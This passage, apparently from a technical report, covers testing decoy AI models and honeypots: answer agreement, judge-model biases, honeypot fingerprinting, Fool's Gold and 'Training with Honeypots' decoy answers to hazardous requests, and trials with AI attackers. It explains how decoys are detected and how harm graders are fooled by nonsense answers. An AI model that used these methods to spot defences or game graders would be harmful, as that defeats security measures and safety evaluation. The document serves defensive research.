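A distinguishing game shows whether an attacker can identify a decoy, but not always what the defender should fix. To find that out, a tester can send the same requests to the decoy and the original and compare each pair of answers. The share of pairs that agree is a simple measure of fidelity.

A good set of test requests includes attacks the defender has recorded, innocent requests that the gateway diverted by mistake, and questions that someone might ask to find out which model is replying. The tester sends each request twice to both the decoy and the original, with the same system prompt, settings and conversation history. Exact matching works for error messages but not for prose, so a judge model usually decides whether two answers mean the same thing. The tester then compares how often the decoy's answers match the original's with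 how often the original's two answers match each other.

### Why the original has to answer twice

Language models often give different answers to the same question, even at temperature 0, where they always pick the most probable next token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes an experiment in which a Qwen3 model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The answers differed because the server processes requests in batches, whose size depends on how many requests other users send. Batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes how it rounds them.

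The most common answer appeared only 78 times, so a second run would have matched the first less than 8% of the time, whichever answer came first. A tester who required exact matches would therefore reject a perfect copy of this model more than 90% of the time.

Comparing meanings helps, but some disagreement remains. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) put the same reasoning questions to each model twice. GPT-5 gave the same answer 93.7% of the time and Qwen3.5-9B 64.8% of the time. On those questions, 65% agreement with the original would be poor for a decoy of GPT-5 but normal for a perfect copy of Qwen3.5-9B.

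An attacker's ability to detect a decoy depends heavily on the baseline, the rate at which the original agrees with itself. Suppose a decoy agrees with the original on 93% of requests, and an attacker knows the original's answers to 50 of them. If the original agrees with itself 99% of the time, the attacker can flag any system that gives two or more answers that differ from the known ones. Assuming the answers are independent, this catches 87% of decoys and wrongly flags the original 9% of the time, an advantage of 0.78. If the original agrees with itself only 94% of the time, counting differing answers gives an advantage of at most about 0.11.

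To estimate the shortfall, the tester compares the original's first answer with its second answer and with the decoy's. Let $b$ be the number of requests on which only the original's second answer agrees with the first, and $c$ the number on which only the decoy's answer does. With $n$ requests, the shortfall and its 90% interval are

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.645}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

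With 300 requests, $b=18$ and $c=9$, the shortfall is 0.03 and the interval runs from about 0.002 to 0.058. The decoy would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.10 but fail one with a margin of 0.05. More repetitions give a steadier baseline for each question. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) used 30 answers to each question and averaged the similarity in meaning between every pair of answers.

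The baseline has to come from the original itself. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, asked models to pick the most important sentences in web documents, and subtracted the overlap expected from the sentences' position and length alone. The resulting agreement was 0.272 between two runs of GPT-5.4, 0.203 between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, a rival company's model, and only 0.101 between two runs of GPT-4o. A tester who used GPT-4o's baseline would conclude that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 were at least as alike as two runs of the same model.

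A decoy can even score above the baseline and still be easy to identify. Suppose the original answers a question with 42 in 60% of runs and 47 in the rest. Two of its answers match 52% of the time ($0.6^2+0.4^2$). A decoy that always answers 42 matches the original 60% of the time, which is better than a perfect copy would do. The problem becomes clear when the decoy answers twice, because it never varies. If $A_{OO}$ and $A_{DD}$ are the rates at which the original and the decoy agree with themselves, and $A_{OD}$ is the rate at which they agree with each other, the tester can calculate

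$$A_{OO}+A_{DD}-2A_{OD}$$

This is the squared MMD from the previous section, with agreement as the kernel. It is 0 for a perfect copy and 0.32 in this example.

Coarse scoring can also hide differences. In *A Thousand Faces* (2026), language models played people responding to persuasive messages. When responses were scored only on whether the person accepted the message, different models agreed 89% to 96% of the time, and repeated runs of one model agreed 90% to 97%. With seven possible labels, agreement was 51% to 60% between models and 57% to 75% between runs of one model. A yes-or-no judgment of whether two answers mean the same thing is similarly coarse, so it can miss differences between a decoy and the original.

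### HoneyRoute's 300 requests

Jin measured the fidelity of HoneyRoute's decoys on 300 innocent requests from a production service. The production model had 8 billion parameters and the replica had 9 billion. A judge model, GLM-5.3, decided whether each decoy answer meant the same as the production model's answer. It had to answer yes or no before giving its reasons.

Jin scored the replica alone, a version that added a fake credential to the end of every answer, and a version that added one as a natural aside only when the request looked suspicious. Jin did not separately score the library of prepared answers that HoneyRoute's cheaper decoy uses.

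| Decoy | Same meaning, among judged pairs | Counting unjudged pairs as different | With the order of answers swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replica | 264 of 284 (93%) | 88% | About 93% |
| Bait in every answer | 19 of 249 (8%) | 6% | 80% |
| Selective bait | 224 of 252 (89%) | 75% | 85% |

Sampling error alone gives the replica's score a 95% interval of about 89% to 95%, and the missing verdicts add more uncertainty. Jin attributes them to the judge's availability, and leaving them out would be harmless if they were missing at random. But the judge returned no verdict on 16 of the replica's pairs, compared with 51 for constant bait and 48 for selective bait. The judge may have been less available during the bait runs, or the fake credentials may have caused the failures.

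If all the missing verdicts were disagreements, the replica would score 88% and selective bait 75%. If they were all agreements, the scores would be 93% and 91%. The reported four-point gap could therefore be much larger or close to zero. A tester should resubmit failed pairs, decide in advance how to count any that still fail, and report both extremes.

The score for selective bait should also be interpreted cautiously, because 116 of the 300 innocent requests triggered the bait. If the answers without bait agreed with the production model as often as the replica's did, about 82% of the answers with bait must have passed too. The judge therefore seems to have accepted most answers that contained an unrequested credential, but a human attacker might be more suspicious of them.

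The biggest omission is a score for the production model against itself. Jin's notes give a sampling temperature of 0.7, so the production model probably answers the same question differently sometimes, but the results don't show how often. The replica's 93% could be close to perfect or, as in the earlier example, low enough for an attacker to identify it within 50 questions.

### Checking the judge

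Jin checked the judge by swapping the answers, making the decoy's answer the reference and the production model's the candidate. The order shouldn't affect whether two answers mean the same thing, but for the decoy with constant bait, the swap changed 72% of the verdicts from no to yes and raised the score from 0.08 to 0.80. Jin suggests that the judge treated the credential as a disqualifying addition in the candidate but as boilerplate in the reference. The judge's instructions should specify whether additions count as differences. When judging a decoy, additions should count, because the attacker will see them.

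Order affects judge models in other tasks too. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges chose between pairs of summaries. Reversing the order changed the winner in 24% of pairs for the most consistent judge and 53% for the least consistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found inconsistency rates of 25% to 76% in three smaller models and judged every pair in both orders to correct for this. If a pair counts as agreeing only when the judge says yes in both orders, the replica's score falls to about 88%.

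The replica's overall score barely changed after the swap, and the two passes gave the same verdict on 89.6% of pairs. That sounds reassuring, but the judge said yes about 93% of the time in both passes. Two judges who said yes at random that often would agree on $0.93^2+0.07^2$, or 87%, of pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement expected by chance $p_e$:

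$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.896-0.870}{1-0.870}=0.20$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *A Repeated-Measurement Study for Cultural Analytics of English Song Lyrics* (2026) also found high raw agreement but weaker kappa when one label was much more common than the others.

Kappa was low because the judge seldom repeated its no verdicts. The reported rates imply that when it rejected a pair in one order, it rejected the same pair in the other order only about a quarter of the time. Jin instead attributes the low value to a low ceiling on kappa when almost every verdict is yes. That isn't quite right, since two passes with the same share of yes verdicts could still agree perfectly and reach a kappa of 1. The overall score was stable, but the judge was a poor guide to which answers needed fixing. This is another reason to measure the original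 against itself with the same judge, because erratic verdicts will affect both scores.

Jin also gave 89 pairs from the replica and the decoy with constant bait to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a judge from another model family. The two judges agreed on 74% of the replica's pairs, with a kappa of 0.45. Raw agreement was lower than in the swap test, but kappa was higher because Jin drew pairs from both the accepted and the rejected groups. With more rejected pairs in the sample, chance agreement fell to about 53%.

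Nearly all the disagreements were pairs that GLM-5.3 had rejected and DeepSeek accepted. After Jin reweighted the sample to match the full set, DeepSeek's score for the replica was also 93%. In that calculation, each sampled pair that GLM-5.3 had accepted represents several others, so a few verdicts could change the result. For the decoy with constant bait, each judge accepted 42% of the sampled pairs, but they disagreed about 16, eight in each direction. Similar totals don't show that either judge is right about individual answers, so people should label some of the pairs as well.

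### What the score leaves out

Comparing answers to innocent requests helps predict what a misrouted customer would see, but attackers send different requests. Two models may give the same advice about a spreadsheet but respond differently when asked for their hidden instructions. A tester can measure such differences by sending recorded attacks to both the decoy and a private copy of the production model. The tester should report scores separately for each kind of request.

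Answers with the same meaning can also differ in length, tone and layout, which the statistical tests in the previous section can detect. Timing has to be compared separately. Jin reports 20.9 seconds per request for the production model and 9.1 seconds for the replica, but explains that the production model was handling much longer requests, so the figures don't show whether timing would expose the replica. To find out, a tester would have to send the same requests to both systems under similar load, then compare the delay before the first word and the speed of the words that follow.

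In *SoK*, a survey of honeypots and language models, Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) call timing a "critical and unresolved challenge". In *LLMHoney*, Malhotra (2025) used language models to imitate a server's command line, and the most reliable models took about three seconds on average to respond. That is slow for a command line but unremarkable for a chatbot, so a decoy should match the original's speed rather than respond as fast as possible. Bridges and colleagues describe another honeypot that was sometimes unrealistically slow and sometimes unusually fast, and *Honeyval* found that attackers detected some faster decoys more often than slower ones.

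Scoring single requests also misses failures of memory. Bridges and colleagues list replies that contradict the session's history as a known fault of language-model honeypots. *Design and Development of an Intelligent LLM-based LDAP Honeypot* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which keeping the conversation's context proved important and GPT-3.5 struggled to give the correct date and time.

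HoneyRoute could have similar problems when it switches models partway through a conversation. If the gateway diverts the fifth message, the decoy needs the first four and any files or preferences the service has stored. A tester can mention a random code word in an early message, trigger the diversion, then ask for the code word.

Some requests should also have effects outside the conversation. A language model can generate output showing that a download succeeded, but as Bridges and colleagues note, an attacker who controls the other server will see that no traffic arrived. An attacker could test a decoy chatbot that only simulates opening web pages in the same way, by asking it to visit an address they control and watching for the visit.

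### How small details exposed earlier honeypots

Functional tests, such as those in *Honeyval*, can show that a decoy handles ordinary requests correctly, but an attacker may still be able to recognise a decoy whose answers are all correct. *Bitter Harvest* (Vetterl and Clayton, 2018) studied nine honeypots that imitated web servers and remote-login servers. The honeypots' developers had used ready-made libraries or their own code to handle the network protocols, and this software differed from real servers in details that the published standards left open.

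Vetterl and Clayton searched for these differences automatically. For SSH, the standard protocol for secure remote login, they sent about 158 million probes to 14 real and fake implementations. They turned each response into a list of features and chose the probe whose responses were least alike. After doing the same for two other protocols, they scanned most of the internet's IPv4 addresses and found 7,605 honeypots. For SSH, a single probe had an equal error rate of 1.8% and worked before the attacker logged in. The probes left no meaningful entries in the logs of the honeypots they tested, so the operators would not have known that someone had identified their decoys.

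Tiny differences distinguished the honeypots from OpenSSH, the most widely used real server. The SSH standard recommends filling the unused space in a message with random bytes. The honeypots did this, but OpenSSH had switched to null characters, so following the recommendation made the honeypots recognisable. When a client announced protocol version 2.2, the honeypots' library returned the error "bad version 2.2", while OpenSSH carried on. Another error message differed only in a capital B.

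Operators also made their decoys easier to detect by copying them. In the first scan, 1,006 of the 2,844 SSH honeypots shared 71 host keys, which are supposed to be unique to each server. Anyone who recognised one of these honeypots could search for its key to find the others that used it. A defender who plants the same fake credential in several decoy models would create the same problem.

An average similarity score would have hidden most of these tells. The honeypot Cowrie averaged a similarity of 0.94 to a real Ubuntu server across all the probes for Telnet, an older remote-login protocol. Yet one well-chosen probe identified 938 copies of Cowrie in the later scan. A fidelity score of 93% is also an average, so it could hide a tell in the same way.

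Correcting these details one at a time did not work well. At the second scan, 72% of the installations of Kippo, an older honeypot, were still vulnerable to a fingerprinting method published in 2014. In *Counting Outdated Honeypots*, Vetterl, Clayton and Walden (2019) again found thousands of Kippo and Cowrie honeypots in scans spread over a year. Vetterl and Clayton argued that the only robust solution was for honeypots to run the same protocol code as the systems they imitate, and modified OpenSSH to serve as Cowrie's front end.

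The same advice applies to decoy models, because identical weights can behave differently on different software or hardware. In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) ran the same models on 30 combinations of serving software and hardware, and trained classifiers to identify the components from the text of the replies. At temperature 0, the classifiers were always right, with as few as 113 prompts. At higher temperatures, they identified which of four programs was the main serving software 76% to 80% of the time on average, and were less accurate about the hardware.

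The attacker in that study already knows the model and its system prompt, and can build reference copies of the candidate systems. This is realistic when the models are open, but much harder when the service is proprietary. Where possible, a defender should still run the decoy on the same software and hardware as the original, as Jin did with the replica's serving software, and put both behind the same front end so that the same code produces their error messages.

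### Channels to compare

Bridges and colleagues group the ways of detecting a honeypot by whether they examine its contents and configuration, its outputs and behaviour, the limits of what it can do, or a combination of these. The following checklist adapts their categories to decoy models. In every row, the tester should also compare the original with itself, so that normal variation isn't mistaken for a sign of a decoy.

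| Channel | What to compare |
|---|---|
| Meaning | Agreement between the systems and within each one, with the judge seeing both orders |
| Style | Length, layout, tone, favourite phrases and how much the answers vary |
| Refusals | Which requests each system refuses, and in what words |
| Errors and limits | Responses to malformed, oversized and too-frequent requests, character by character |
| Timing | Delay before the first word and speed afterwards, for the same requests under similar load |
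| Technical data | Headers, field order, model names, token counts and the way the text arrives in pieces |
| Memory | Facts from earlier messages, stored files and preferences, before and after diversion |
| Current information | Date, time, account details and recent changes to the service |
| Outside effects | Whether searches, downloads and messages really happen |
| Links between decoys | Repeated credentials, keys or prepared answers across accounts and sessions |
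| Combinations | Whether a classifier that uses all the channels together can separate the systems |

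## Judging whether the decoy's outputs are believable

Fidelity is a poor guide to credibility, because an attacker who has nothing to compare an answer with can be convinced by a wrong one or made suspicious by a correct one. Testers often ask only whether an output is "realistic", which combines four questions that each need their own measurement.

| Question | Measurement | Who or what judges |
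|---|---|---|
| Does the output look as good as a real one? | Quality scores, or choices between real and fake outputs | An automated grader, or people with the attacker's expertise |
| Does it carry a tell? | How well someone who has studied known fakes can pick out new ones | A classifier trained on labelled examples, or an informed reader |
| Does it fit the decoy's other outputs? | Contradictions, repetition and odd patterns across a session or a set of decoys | A judge model that sees the whole session, with people checking a sample |
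| Would the attacker act on it? | Whether they open the file, try the password or rely on the answer | The attacker, through what they do |

### Apparent quality in Fool's Gold

The false answers that a Fool's Gold model gives after tampering must look as good as true ones. Russinovich tested this on eight models with hazardous requests from two public benchmarks, StrongREJECT and HarmBench. After the same tampering, a defended and an undefended version of each model answered every request twice. StrongREJECT's automated grader scored how good each answer looked from 0 to 1. A separate judge model, GPT-4.1, checked the critical elements of each answer for a fatal flaw, an error that would make the procedure fail without a layperson knowing why.

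In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the defended model's average quality score was within 0.18 of the undefended model's. Both exceptions were on HarmBench, where the defended gemma-4-31B scored 0.29 lower and the defended Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.40 higher. The answers differed far more in correctness. Among answers that scored at least 0.5 for quality, those from the defended models had fatal flaws more often in every combination, by 15 to 87 percentage points. For Qwen3-14B on StrongREJECT, the rate was 98% for the defended model and 38% for the undefended one.

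These averages mix the quality of the answers with the number of refusals. After tampering, the undefended Qwen3.5-27B still refused 41% of the HarmBench requests, while the defended version refused none. If refusals score zero, the remaining answers averaged about 1.00 for the undefended model and 0.99 for the defended one, so refusals explain nearly all of the gap. The defended models' false answers do seem to lose some apparent quality, because with the same correction they score lower than the undefended models' answers in all 16 combinations, by up to 0.27, although rounding could account for the smallest gaps.

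An attacker who has only the defended model can't see that loss, because they have no undefended scores to compare. They could run the grader themselves and keep only the answers that score well, but this would hardly have helped. Among answers that scored at least 0.5, the share with fatal flaws was never more than three percentage points lower than among all answers, and in half the combinations it was higher, partly because the cut-off removes refusals.

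The grader misses these flaws because it doesn't check facts. Russinovich found the same problem in a third benchmark, FORTRESS, which awards marks for including expected content. An automatic procedure made 24 top-scoring answers false, and none lost a mark.

The figures for fatal flaws also depend on a judge model. An expert relabelled a sample without seeing the judge's verdicts and confirmed 86% of the fatal flaws the judge had reported, excluding cases the expert could not decide. But the judge had missed 17 of the 22 flawed answers the expert found from undefended models, and only 6 of the 39 from defended models. Correcting for the expert's stricter verdicts roughly halves the defence's estimated effect, but the effect remains positive.

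### Looking for tells

An answer can score well for quality and still contain a phrase or habit that marks it as fake. Before training, Russinovich used rules and automated checks to remove listed warning signs, such as disclaimers and hedging, from the example decoys. After training, searching what the models wrote for the same signs barely helped an attacker choose sound answers.

A fixed list can't catch a tell that nobody has thought of, so Russinovich also trained text classifiers on 6,272 answers labelled as flawed or sound. All the answers to a given request went into either the training set or the test set, so a classifier couldn't succeed by memorising requests. The best classifier had an AUROC of 0.557 (95% interval 0.520 to 0.593). AUROC is the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen flawed answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one, so guessing gives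 0.5. This classifier relied on length and style. A version that used only the meaning of the text reached 0.529.

That result suggests that the tells were weak, but in a later test in the same paper, a classifier that counted short sequences of words reached 0.927 on the defended Qwen3-14B when it had plenty of labelled answers. Russinovich doesn't explain why the two tests differ. The classifier may have partly learned which requests attract flawed answers, since another classifier did little better than chance (0.530) at picking out the decoys among answers to the same request. The false details may also recur often enough for a word counter to learn them. In either case, an attacker with labels could do better than 0.557. A tester should report how well a classifier picks out decoys both among answers to the same request and among answers to different requests.

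Training can also create tells that were absent from the data. In the second stage of Fool's Gold, the model produces its own answers, a judge model labels them, and training rewards the flawed answers over the usable ones. If some flawed answers share a recognisable phrase, the reward makes the model use that phrase more, and the next round builds on that habit. This happened even though the original examples had passed every check. Russinovich then stopped rewarding flawed answers that contained suspicious vocabulary, which held the share of recognisable answers to 1.7%.

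Checking the data once is not enough, so a tester should sample the model after each round of training, compare the frequencies of words and short phrases with those from the previous round, and train a new classifier on the latest answers.

### Why a judge model's approval is weak evidence

Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026) show in *Training with Honeypots* how far an automated judge can differ from a human reader. They generated decoy answers to harmful requests, designed to trigger automated harm detectors but be useless in practice. They then trained models to produce such answers instead of usable ones whenever an attack gets past their refusals.

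In one published example, someone asks how to make malware, and the decoy answer is to tap the left Ctrl key three times, then the right one three times. A StrongREJECT grader gave it 0.91 out of 1, compared with 0.98 for an answer with real instructions. Another decoy answer, which recommends building a quantum computer by gluing a toaster oven to a bicycle, scored 0.96.

Simko and colleagues also asked six AI safety researchers outside their team to rate real harmful answers and decoys on scales from 0 to 4.

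| Measurement | Real harmful answers | Decoy answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as harmful by the combined automated judges | 93.3% | 90.6% |
| Flagged as usable by a judge told to look for nonsense | 78.2% | 36.1% |
| Human rating: on topic | 3.68 | 2.38 |
| Human rating: makes sense | 3.65 | 1.48 |
| Human rating: usable | 3.38 | 1.50 |

An attacker who relied on the combined judges and treated every unflagged answer as a decoy would have an advantage of only 0.027. One of the judges, WildGuard, flagged decoys slightly more often than real answers. Human raters, however, saw a large difference between the same decoys and real answers. Their ratings of whether a decoy made sense had a standard deviation of 1.59, wide for a five-point scale, so some decoys must have seemed much more sensible than others.

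The instructions for generating the decoys asked for text that would look "completely like a joke to a human reading it". The experiment therefore can't show how often a judge is wrong about decoys written to be convincing, but it does show that standard judges can give near-perfect approval to text that most readers would laugh at.

The judges and the readers assessed different things. A harm detector mainly has to detect whether a model complied with a request, and a confident tone and vocabulary from the right field are usually good signs that it did. Someone who wants to use the answer has to work out whether the steps make sense. A judge's approval is even weaker evidence that a decoy is believable if the defender used that judge to select decoys or to train the model that writes them, because the decoys have then been fitted to whatever the judge scores highly.

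Attackers can also choose a better judge. When Simko and colleagues explicitly told an open safety model to look for nonsensical and unusable steps, the gap between real answers and decoys grew to 42 percentage points. A judge's rejection is therefore more informative than its approval, because an attacker can run the same model that spotted the decoy, and a person or a differently instructed model might still spot a decoy that the judge missed.

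A judge's approval does matter when the attacker is an automated pipeline that collects whatever a standard judge accepts. Simko and colleagues mainly considered this kind of attacker, and their decoys would force it to pay for a stronger judge or for human review. That result is useful, but any claim based on it should name the pipeline and the judge, because it doesn't extend to the person who eventually reads the output.

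Making a decoy more convincing can also make it more useful to the attacker. Simko and colleagues generated four sets of decoys with increasing structure and technical vocabulary. The average StrongREJECT score rose from 0.61 to 0.86 across the sets, but the share that the stricter judge rated usable also rose, from 15% to 76%. The stricter judge may have misclassified fluent nonsense as real instructions, or the decoys may have begun to include real ones. Only someone who knows the subject could tell which, so plausibility and correctness need separate ratings.

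Fool's Gold changes critical details in otherwise normal answers, so its decoys are probably far more plausible than the Ctrl-key example. This is a guess, because Russinovich lists blinded human ratings of plausibility among the things not yet measured, and the expert checked only whether the answers were correct.

Testers should compare a judge model's verdicts with people's on the same kind of decoy before using it. *ReconPotBench* (2026), which evaluates language-model honeypots that imitate a Linux system, did this for 416 exchanges. Two graduate researchers agreed with the judge model on 91% of verdicts about authenticity, 97% about consistency and 91% about usefulness to an attacker. These rates are not corrected for chance agreement, and all the exchanges came from one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The check would be more demanding if it included deliberately absurd outputs, because a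 judge that accepts those can't support a claim about credibility.

### A two-choice test with people

Bowen and colleagues called human evaluation the gold standard for decoy documents. Their believability experiment, in which an attacker picks the authentic document from a pair, also works for model outputs. For each pair, the tester sends a recorded attack to both the decoy and a private copy of the original model, then shows the two answers in random order.

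Suppose ten people with the attacker's likely expertise each judge ten different pairs, and they pick the genuine answer in 58 of the 100. The 95% interval for their accuracy is

$$0.58 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.58\times0.42}{100}} \approx 0.58 \pm 0.10$$

The interval includes 50%, so the raters may have been guessing, but that isn't enough for the decoy to pass. If the tester decided beforehand that accuracy must be between 40% and 60%, the whole 90% interval has to lie within those limits. It runs from 50% to 66%, so the decoy fails. With these limits, a decoy whose answers are indistinguishable needs about 215 pairs to have an 80% chance of passing.

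A two-choice test is easier than judging one answer alone. A rater with an advantage of $a$ on single answers could apply the same rule to both answers in a pair, guess when the verdicts match, and be right with probability $1/2 + a/2$. If raters who make full use of the comparison reach 58%, their advantage on single answers is therefore at most 0.16. AUROC can be compared with these accuracies because it is the accuracy a classifier would have in a two-choice test. Given one flawed and one sound answer, the two classifiers for Fool's Gold would have picked correctly 55.7% and 92.7% of the time.

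An average score can hide one very good rater. The 58 correct choices could come from one person who got all ten right and nine who got 48 of 90 between them, which is close to guessing. If all ten were guessing, the chance that any of them would get all ten right would be about 1%. The tester should give a rater who does this well new pairs and ask what they noticed, because one attacker who finds a tell can publish it.

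A test's result can also depend on who scores it. In *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), the developers of a framework for investigating intrusions with fake cloud storage scored the framework's investigation reports themselves. The paper recommends that future evaluations use assessors from outside the team, remove anything that identifies the condition, randomise the order and report how far the assessors agree. These precautions also suit tests of believability, where developers already know what their own decoys look like.

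Rating scales are easier to run than two-choice tests but harder to interpret. For *SBASH* (2025), nine people used a decoy command line for five minutes and rated its realism from 1 to 5. Four described themselves as beginners in cybersecurity and only one as advanced. Participants usefully pointed out missing keyboard shortcuts and slow replies, and one suggested that the slowness could give the decoy away. But a score of 4 means little until similar people have also rated a real server without knowing whether it is real.

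A single score can also combine qualities that should be judged separately. *Act as a Honeytoken Generator!* (2024) evaluated fake versions of robots.txt, a file that tells search engines which parts of a website to skip. It awarded up to five points for human impression, three for similarity to popular sites and two for correct format, so a file that every attacker would recognise as a trap could score five out of ten. The impression score also mixed tidiness with realism and temptation. A file whose paths were realistic and suspicious enough got only 2.5 of the five points if it had minor faults such as duplicate entries.

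### Honeywords and the easiest cases

Fake passwords led to a stricter version of the two-choice test. *Honeywords* (Juels and Rivest, 2013) proposed storing several false passwords, called honeywords, beside each user's real one. Someone who steals and cracks the password file must then guess which of, say, 20 candidates for each account is real. A separate secure server stores a record of the real one and raises an alarm if anybody tries to log in with a honeyword.

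Juels and Rivest define security using a game in which the attacker sees all $k$ candidate passwords for an account and either guesses which is real or passes. A method of generating honeywords is $\varepsilon$-flat if $\varepsilon$ is the highest chance any attacker can have of being right when they guess. It is perfectly flat if $\varepsilon = 1/k$, which is 5% for 20 candidates. With two candidates, this is 1/2, the same standard as for a perfect decoy document.

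The attacker's option to pass on an account makes the test much harder to satisfy. Suppose 10% of users choose passwords that contain their own names, and the honeywords never do. An attacker who had to guess for every account would succeed 14.5% of the time ($0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.05$). An attacker who can pass will guess only for the obvious accounts and always be right, so $\varepsilon$ is 1.

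Attackers can be just as selective with a decoy model's answers. Russinovich found that someone who monitored the internal activity of the defended Qwen3-14B could filter out flawed answers by keeping only 12.5% of its outputs. Testers should therefore ask raters how confident they are and report accuracy both overall and on their most confident choices. If raters are right 58% of the time overall but 95% of the time when they feel sure, they can reliably identify the decoy from only some of its outputs.

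Imperfect flatness can be good enough when wrong guesses expose the attacker. Juels and Rivest suggest that even a 25% chance of catching each guess could reveal widespread use of a stolen file. An attacker who tried ten accounts would have about a 6% chance of avoiding every alarm ($0.75^{10}$), assuming the guesses are independent. The same reasoning applies to fake credentials planted by a chatbot decoy, but not to Fool's Gold, which raises no alarm.

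Flatness has proved difficult to achieve. *A Security Analysis of Honeywords* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) calls generating honeywords that resemble real passwords a "deep and sophisticated challenge", despite the simplicity of the idea. *Password Guessing-Based Legacy-UI Honeywords Generation Strategies for Achieving Flatness* reports that several earlier methods often fall short. It tested new methods on real password data against one known attack, and three met the standard for perfect flatness. Such a test is better evidence than an argument that the honeywords should look right. But the definition covers every possible attacker, so a result against one attack gives only a lower limit on $\varepsilon$.

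### Do the outputs fit together?

Outputs that are convincing individually can still reveal a decoy when compared. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, the automated attacker ARTEX distrusted one service because it reported success even for a connection to a closed port, and another because it returned the same block of credentials whenever a request contained a common attack pattern. ARTEX found these problems by sending control requests, which a real service would have rejected or answered differently. A tester should do the same with a chatbot decoy, for example by asking for a file that was never uploaded or entering a password that can't be right.

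Automated measures of fit can be misleading. Moore's *ML Enabled Cyber Deception* describes two ways to check fake email threads. Coherence is the similarity in meaning between consecutive emails, and cohesion is the number of words that an email and its reply have in common. One generated reply repeats the phrase "User ID and/or Account status" three times, after it appeared twice in the previous email. The emails stay on topic and share many words, but the thread makes little sense. These measures can catch an off-topic reply, but a person is still needed to notice an on-topic reply that has no meaningful content.

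The timing and relationships in a decoy's outputs must also be believable. Moore compares generated and real email traffic by the gaps between messages, the hour and day they are sent, and each person's share of the messages. For a chatbot decoy, the equivalent could be a fake company whose staff, projects and dates stay the same whenever the attacker asks about them.

A decoy's outputs can also be too similar to one another. Bowen and colleagues warned that if the same sentence appears in 100 decoys, a single search will find them all. A tester can check for this by collecting outputs from many sessions and searching for long phrases that recur more often than they do in the original model's outputs.

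A decoy's fit with its surroundings may matter more than correct format. *PHANTOM* (2026) generates fake credentials that refer to the organisation they supposedly belong to, and compares them with credentials made from templates. The two kinds had similar scores for valid format (0.876 and 0.842). The difference was not statistically significant, though this doesn't show that the formats were equally good. The two kinds differed by 4.5 standard deviations in how well they fitted the organisation's context. However, fit was one component of the believability score, so better fit automatically raised that score.

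### Would the attacker act on it?

An attacker has to notice bait and want it before acting on it. Researchers call the bait's ability to attract attackers enticement, and Liebowitz and colleagues treat it separately from realism, which is how plausible a fake is. They describe a measure called Topic Semantic Matching, which extracts the main topics from an organisation's real documents and calculates how close a fake file's words are to those topics. It represents words as lists of numbers, with similar meanings close together, so a file can score well without repeating the exact words. Earlier measures counted shared words and missed paraphrases.

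The score is based on the assumption that the intruder searches a document store for the organisation's usual subjects. That is reasonable for a thief looking for engineering plans, but one looking for passwords might ignore a high-scoring engineering report and open a file called "passwords", which would score poorly. Bowen and colleagues suggested checking more directly, by running searches an attacker might use and counting the decoys in the top ten results.

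Trying too hard to make a decoy enticing can make it less realistic. Moore steered a language model towards chosen keywords so that searches would be more likely to find the emails it wrote. In one example, stronger steering produced an email full of repeated image placeholders. A tester who measured only the keywords would have missed this.

*Honeyquest* (2024) asks people instead of calculating a score. Participants see plain text an attacker might come across, such as a list of files, and mark the lines they would exploit and the lines they would avoid. A planted line counts as enticing if they mark it to exploit. The avoid marks distinguish people who recognised the bait as a trap from people who overlooked it, which a count of clicks would not do. Marking a line carries no risk, though, so participants may be bolder than real attackers.

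Attackers' actions may also differ from their stated beliefs. *Beyond Belief* (2026) asked language models to rate the credibility of messages before deciding whether to follow the instructions in them. Four open-weight models followed 65% to 99% of the real malicious messages they had rated as having low credibility. The models also rated artificially generated notices as more credible than real scam texts, but were not significantly more likely to obey them. Asking an AI attacker whether an output seems genuine therefore doesn't show whether it would use that output.

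Actions need careful interpretation too, because someone can believe a decoy without acting on it. In one trial, Bowen and colleagues posted login details for vulnerable machines on web forums and chat channels, and attracted 20 visitors in a week. Almost all of them opened decoys among the first few files they viewed. Five triggered an alarm, mostly by trying passwords from the decoys. More than five may have believed what they read, since some visitors were probably curious people who would never use a stolen password, however real it looked.

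An attacker may also try a password to find out whether it is genuine. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, ARTEX concluded that a leaked administrator password was a decoy because the login failed. The researchers' software found a planted value in 55 of 110 valid runs. In 18 of those, the value appeared only in raw output and ARTEX never recorded it, so counting all 55 as successful deceptions would have been a mistake. A tester should record separately whether the attacker received the bait, noted it, tested it and relied on it, along with any doubts they expressed at each stage.

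## Running trials with human and AI attackers

To find out whether attackers act on a decoy, a tester has to let some attack it. Without controls, the results are easy to misread. An attacker who leaves after ten minutes may have recognised the decoy, run out of ideas, or lacked the skill to break into the real system either. One who stays for two hours may believe the decoy is real, or may be trying to work out what is wrong with it.

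*Optional Traps* shows how much one control condition can change a conclusion. A small AI agent tried to export protected records from a mock service. In the undefended version, a debugging page leaked the real access key, and the agent exported the records in all 20 sessions. In the defended version, the page gave out a fake key, and the agent never succeeded. In a third version, the page didn't exist, and the agent also failed in all 20 sessions. Closing the leak was therefore enough to prevent the export. The fake key also let the gateway identify the attacker and cut off its access in 19 of 20 sessions.

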